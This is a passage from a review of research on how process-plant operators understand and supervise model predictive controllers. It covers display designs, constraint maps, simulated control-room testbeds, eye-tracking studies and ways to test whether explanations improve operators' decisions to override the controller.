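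The redesign replaced much of the table-reading with graphics that show the relevant relations, and organised the screens so that users had to search less. Guerlain and colleagues conclude from a case study that good interface design can improve understanding of how the automation works, but their abstract gives no measured comparison between the old and new displays. Honeywell owns a related patent, *Process variable generalized graphical device display and methods regarding same* by Bullemer, Guerlain and Jamieson (2005), which covers a display with a small graphical device for each process variable. But Elnawawi and colleagues heard from industry contacts that companies had not adopted the redesigned interface as widely as expected, and found many of the same problems in commercial software twenty years later.

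Besides a display of predicted values, Forbes and colleagues recommend highlighting the active limits and discussing with operators simple examples of unexpected but correct behaviour. They report no test of this advice. According to *Visualizing Industrial Multivariable Control Constraints In Operations*, a list of active limits does not always explain a large controller's behaviour, because the limits interact. The paper proposes a parallel-coordinate plot, which gives every variable its own axis and shows all the set points, present values and limits side by side.

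Elnawawi and colleagues deal with the interaction directly. Engineers usually have a table of gains, which lists how much each output eventually changes when one input rises by one unit and the other inputs stay put. But the controller does not keep the other inputs still. Suppose that

$$y_1 = u_1 + 2u_2, \qquad y_2 = u_1 + u_2,$$

and that the controller uses $u_1$ to hold $y_1$ at its limit, while $u_2$ sits at a limit of its own. An operator relaxes the limit on $u_2$, and the controller raises $u_2$ by 1. According to the table, $y_2$ should rise by 1. To keep $y_1$ where it is, however, the controller also lowers $u_1$ by 2, so $y_2$ falls by 1.

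Engineers can calculate the gains that apply under the current limits with an operation called partial pivoting. They sort the inputs into free ones and ones at a limit, and the outputs into ones held at a limit and ones that float. If $K_{11}$ contains the effects of the free inputs on the held outputs, $K_{12}$ those of the limited inputs on the held outputs, and $K_{21}$ and $K_{22}$ the corresponding effects on the floating outputs, then the limited inputs really affect the floating outputs by

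$$K_{22}' = K_{22} - K_{21}K_{11}^{-1}K_{12}.$$

In the example this is $1 - 1 \times 1 \times 2 = -1$. The calculation is common in industry, but engineers have to repeat it whenever the set of active constraints changes.

Elnawawi and colleagues designed a "dynamic constraint map" to show when that set changes. Each row is a variable and each column is a moment in time. The colour shows whether the variable is free, at its upper or lower limit, out of service, or temporarily abandoned because the controller could not satisfy every limit. For the Burnaby refinery's controller, the map replaces more than 400 separate trends. To investigate a problem, the user removes every row whose colour stays the same around the time it occurred, and software groups the remaining rows that change together.

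For the unexplained cut in the feed rate described earlier, this reduced 108 variables to about 30. The engineer then looks up how those 30 affect one another, plots the likely candidates and uses knowledge of the process to identify the cause. Elnawawi and colleagues say the key variables can be isolated in a few minutes, whereas a novice using ordinary trend plots might have to check almost all 108.

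In one common situation, the filter could remove the variable that caused the problem. A variable with a forgotten tight limit may have been at that limit for the whole period on the map, so its row never changes colour and the user removes it. Elnawawi and colleagues advise checking the removed variables later for a root cause, but the user then loses the benefit of the shorter list. The map also doesn't show how fast outputs respond, and it covers only one controller, so it would show a disturbance from a neighbouring unit but not where it came from.

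These tools help engineers investigate past events, but an operator may have only a minute to decide whether to intervene. Elnawawi and colleagues demonstrated the tools on two refinery incidents and collected informal comments from plant engineers, but did not run a formal usability study, which they recommend as future work. The incidents show that the displays contain enough information for an expert to find a cause, but not how often someone else would find it or be led to the wrong one.

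### Simulated control rooms

*A Test Environment to Evaluate the Integration of Operators* (Lindscheid, Bremer and colleagues, 2016) describes a setup for studying operators' trust in automation and new ways for them to interact with advanced controllers. It connects a simulated chemical process to a nonlinear MPC controller that runs while the participant watches. Researchers can build new interfaces quickly in an editor and try them out in a mock control room. The paper's abstract reports no results from participants.

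*A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC)* describes a similar system, which Ranjan and Kaisare built at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras in 2020 because few studies had measured the difficulties operators have with MPC. The system simulates two reactors and a separator, with unreacted material flowing back to the start. Substance A turns into the product B, and at high temperatures B turns into an unwanted by-product. The plant has nine measurements and nine valves. An MPC controller regulates the product's composition by choosing temperature set points, and simple loops adjust the heating and cooling to reach them.

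The participant works at a screen that resembles a real control system, with a second screen that lists the controller's actions in a table. The software logs every keystroke, mouse movement and click, and researchers can add eye trackers or brain-activity sensors. They can also introduce disturbances and failures in the plant or its automation. This matters most for measuring understanding, because the researchers then know which of the controller's surprising moves are correct and which result from a fault. An experiment could also use the table as a baseline for testing a better display, since Guerlain and colleagues found the table format inadequate.

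Ranjan and Kaisare say in their abstract that they will present observations on how different people interact with the controller, but the abstract does not include any. Ranjan, Das and colleagues later published a journal paper on the testbed, *A testbed for studying the interactions between human operators and advanced control* (2023).

In another study at IIT Madras, *Operator's Eye Gaze Analytics for Evaluating Usability of Human Machine Interfaces*, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2022) asked eight graduate students to operate a simulated ethanol plant. After reading a manual and being trained, each student handled six disturbances on a three-screen display while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Frequent long jumps in gaze between two regions of the display suggest that related variables are too far apart. The abstract does not mention MPC, so the study gives some information about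 people but not about MPC.

Srinivasan and Srinivasan also report from their group's earlier work that operators who handled a disturbance successfully looked at the screens in a different pattern from those who failed, and that a measure of how scattered the gaze was could distinguish experts from novices. Gaze recordings can show that an operator never looked at the decisive trend, but they are less informative about whether an operator who did look drew the right conclusion.

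*Human-in-the-Loop* tested people's supervisory decisions on a simulated vinyl acetate plant. The experiment imitated start-up and shutdown, when alarms can flood the screen and information has to pass from one shift to the next. These conditions are closer than steady operation to those in which operators need to take over from MPC.

Most work on explanations has not involved operators. Pathak and colleagues conclude that their SHAP explanations match the operator's understanding of cause and effect in the process, but they judged this themselves and tested no operators.

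### What would show that operators understand?

The simplest test of understanding is to pause the simulation and ask the operator which inputs the controller will move next, in which direction and roughly how far. If the researcher pauses at random and an input stays still in 90% of the recorded steps, an operator who always answers "no change" for that input will be right about 90% of the time. Pauses are more informative just before a limit becomes active, a sensor drops out or a forecast changes. The operator should also take the test again later without the explanations, to show whether they have learned something or only read the answer off the screen.

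There is almost no evidence on whether operators understand MPC controllers or whether explanations help them. Elnawawi and colleagues did not test this, and Guerlain and colleagues' abstract mentions no such test. The closest results come from studies of robots and games, such as an experiment in which generated images helped people identify why an agent had failed.

Being able to predict a controller's actions does not show that an operator understands it, because an operator can also learn to predict a faulty controller. In a harder test, the operator sees surprising actions, some correct and some faulty, and has to tell them apart. For example, an operator might see 40 surprising actions, 10 of them faulty, and be able to override any of them.

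| | Faults overridden, out of 10 | Correct moves overridden, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 8 | 12 |
| With explanations | 5 | 3 |

With explanations, the operator makes the right decision 32 times instead of 26 and overrides the controller 8 times instead of 20, but misses five faults instead of two. The gap between the share of faults overridden and the share of correct moves overridden is 40 percentage points with or without explanations, so the operator has mostly become less willing to intervene, and hardly better at telling faults from correct moves. If a missed fault does more than three times as much harm as an unnecessary override, the plant was better off without the explanations. Real improvement would mean overriding more of the faults and fewer of the correct moves.

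Some evidence on recognising faults comes from adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and machine changes with the situation. A review published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found that adaptive automation improved people's task performance and their understanding of the automation. It also helped operators notice automation failures and recover from them, though the research on this was limited. Adaptive automation changes who does the work, so these findings may not carry over to a display that only explains what MPC is doing.

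Operators also need to judge whether an override will help. An operator may recognise a fault and still make things worse, as when switching to a simple backup controller took Durand's simulated reactor out of its safe region. An operator may also be right to override a controller that is working as designed, if the designers left out a limit that matters. Researchers can test whether an override helped by simulating the same situation with and without it. In a real plant, only one of the two runs is possible, so records of operators switching controllers off are weak evidence of whether doing so helped. Ranjan and Kaisare's testbed could be used for this comparison, since it logs each intervention and simulates the whole plant.

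Speed and satisfaction are easier to measure. Srinivasan and Srinivasan describe earlier comparisons of control-room interfaces by reaction time, total time on a task and a standard usability questionnaire. However, an operator who responds quickly to a correct but surprising move may be making a mistake, and an operator can enjoy using a display that misleads them.

Trust is also a poor substitute for understanding. An Idaho National Laboratory report on automation transparency points out that trust has many bases unrelated to how much information a machine discloses. An operator might trust a controller because it has run for a year without trouble, or because a respected colleague trusts it. Researchers have nevertheless asked about opinions most often. The experts who rated the generated explanations of MPC actions gave their opinions, and nobody checked whether the explanations led to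 better decisions.

A convincing experiment would also have to be larger than those described here. Suppose a better display raises the share of surprising moves that operators judge correctly from 60% to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a study needs about 150 independent judgements with each display, and more if one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Eight students who each face six disturbances provide 48 judgements in total.
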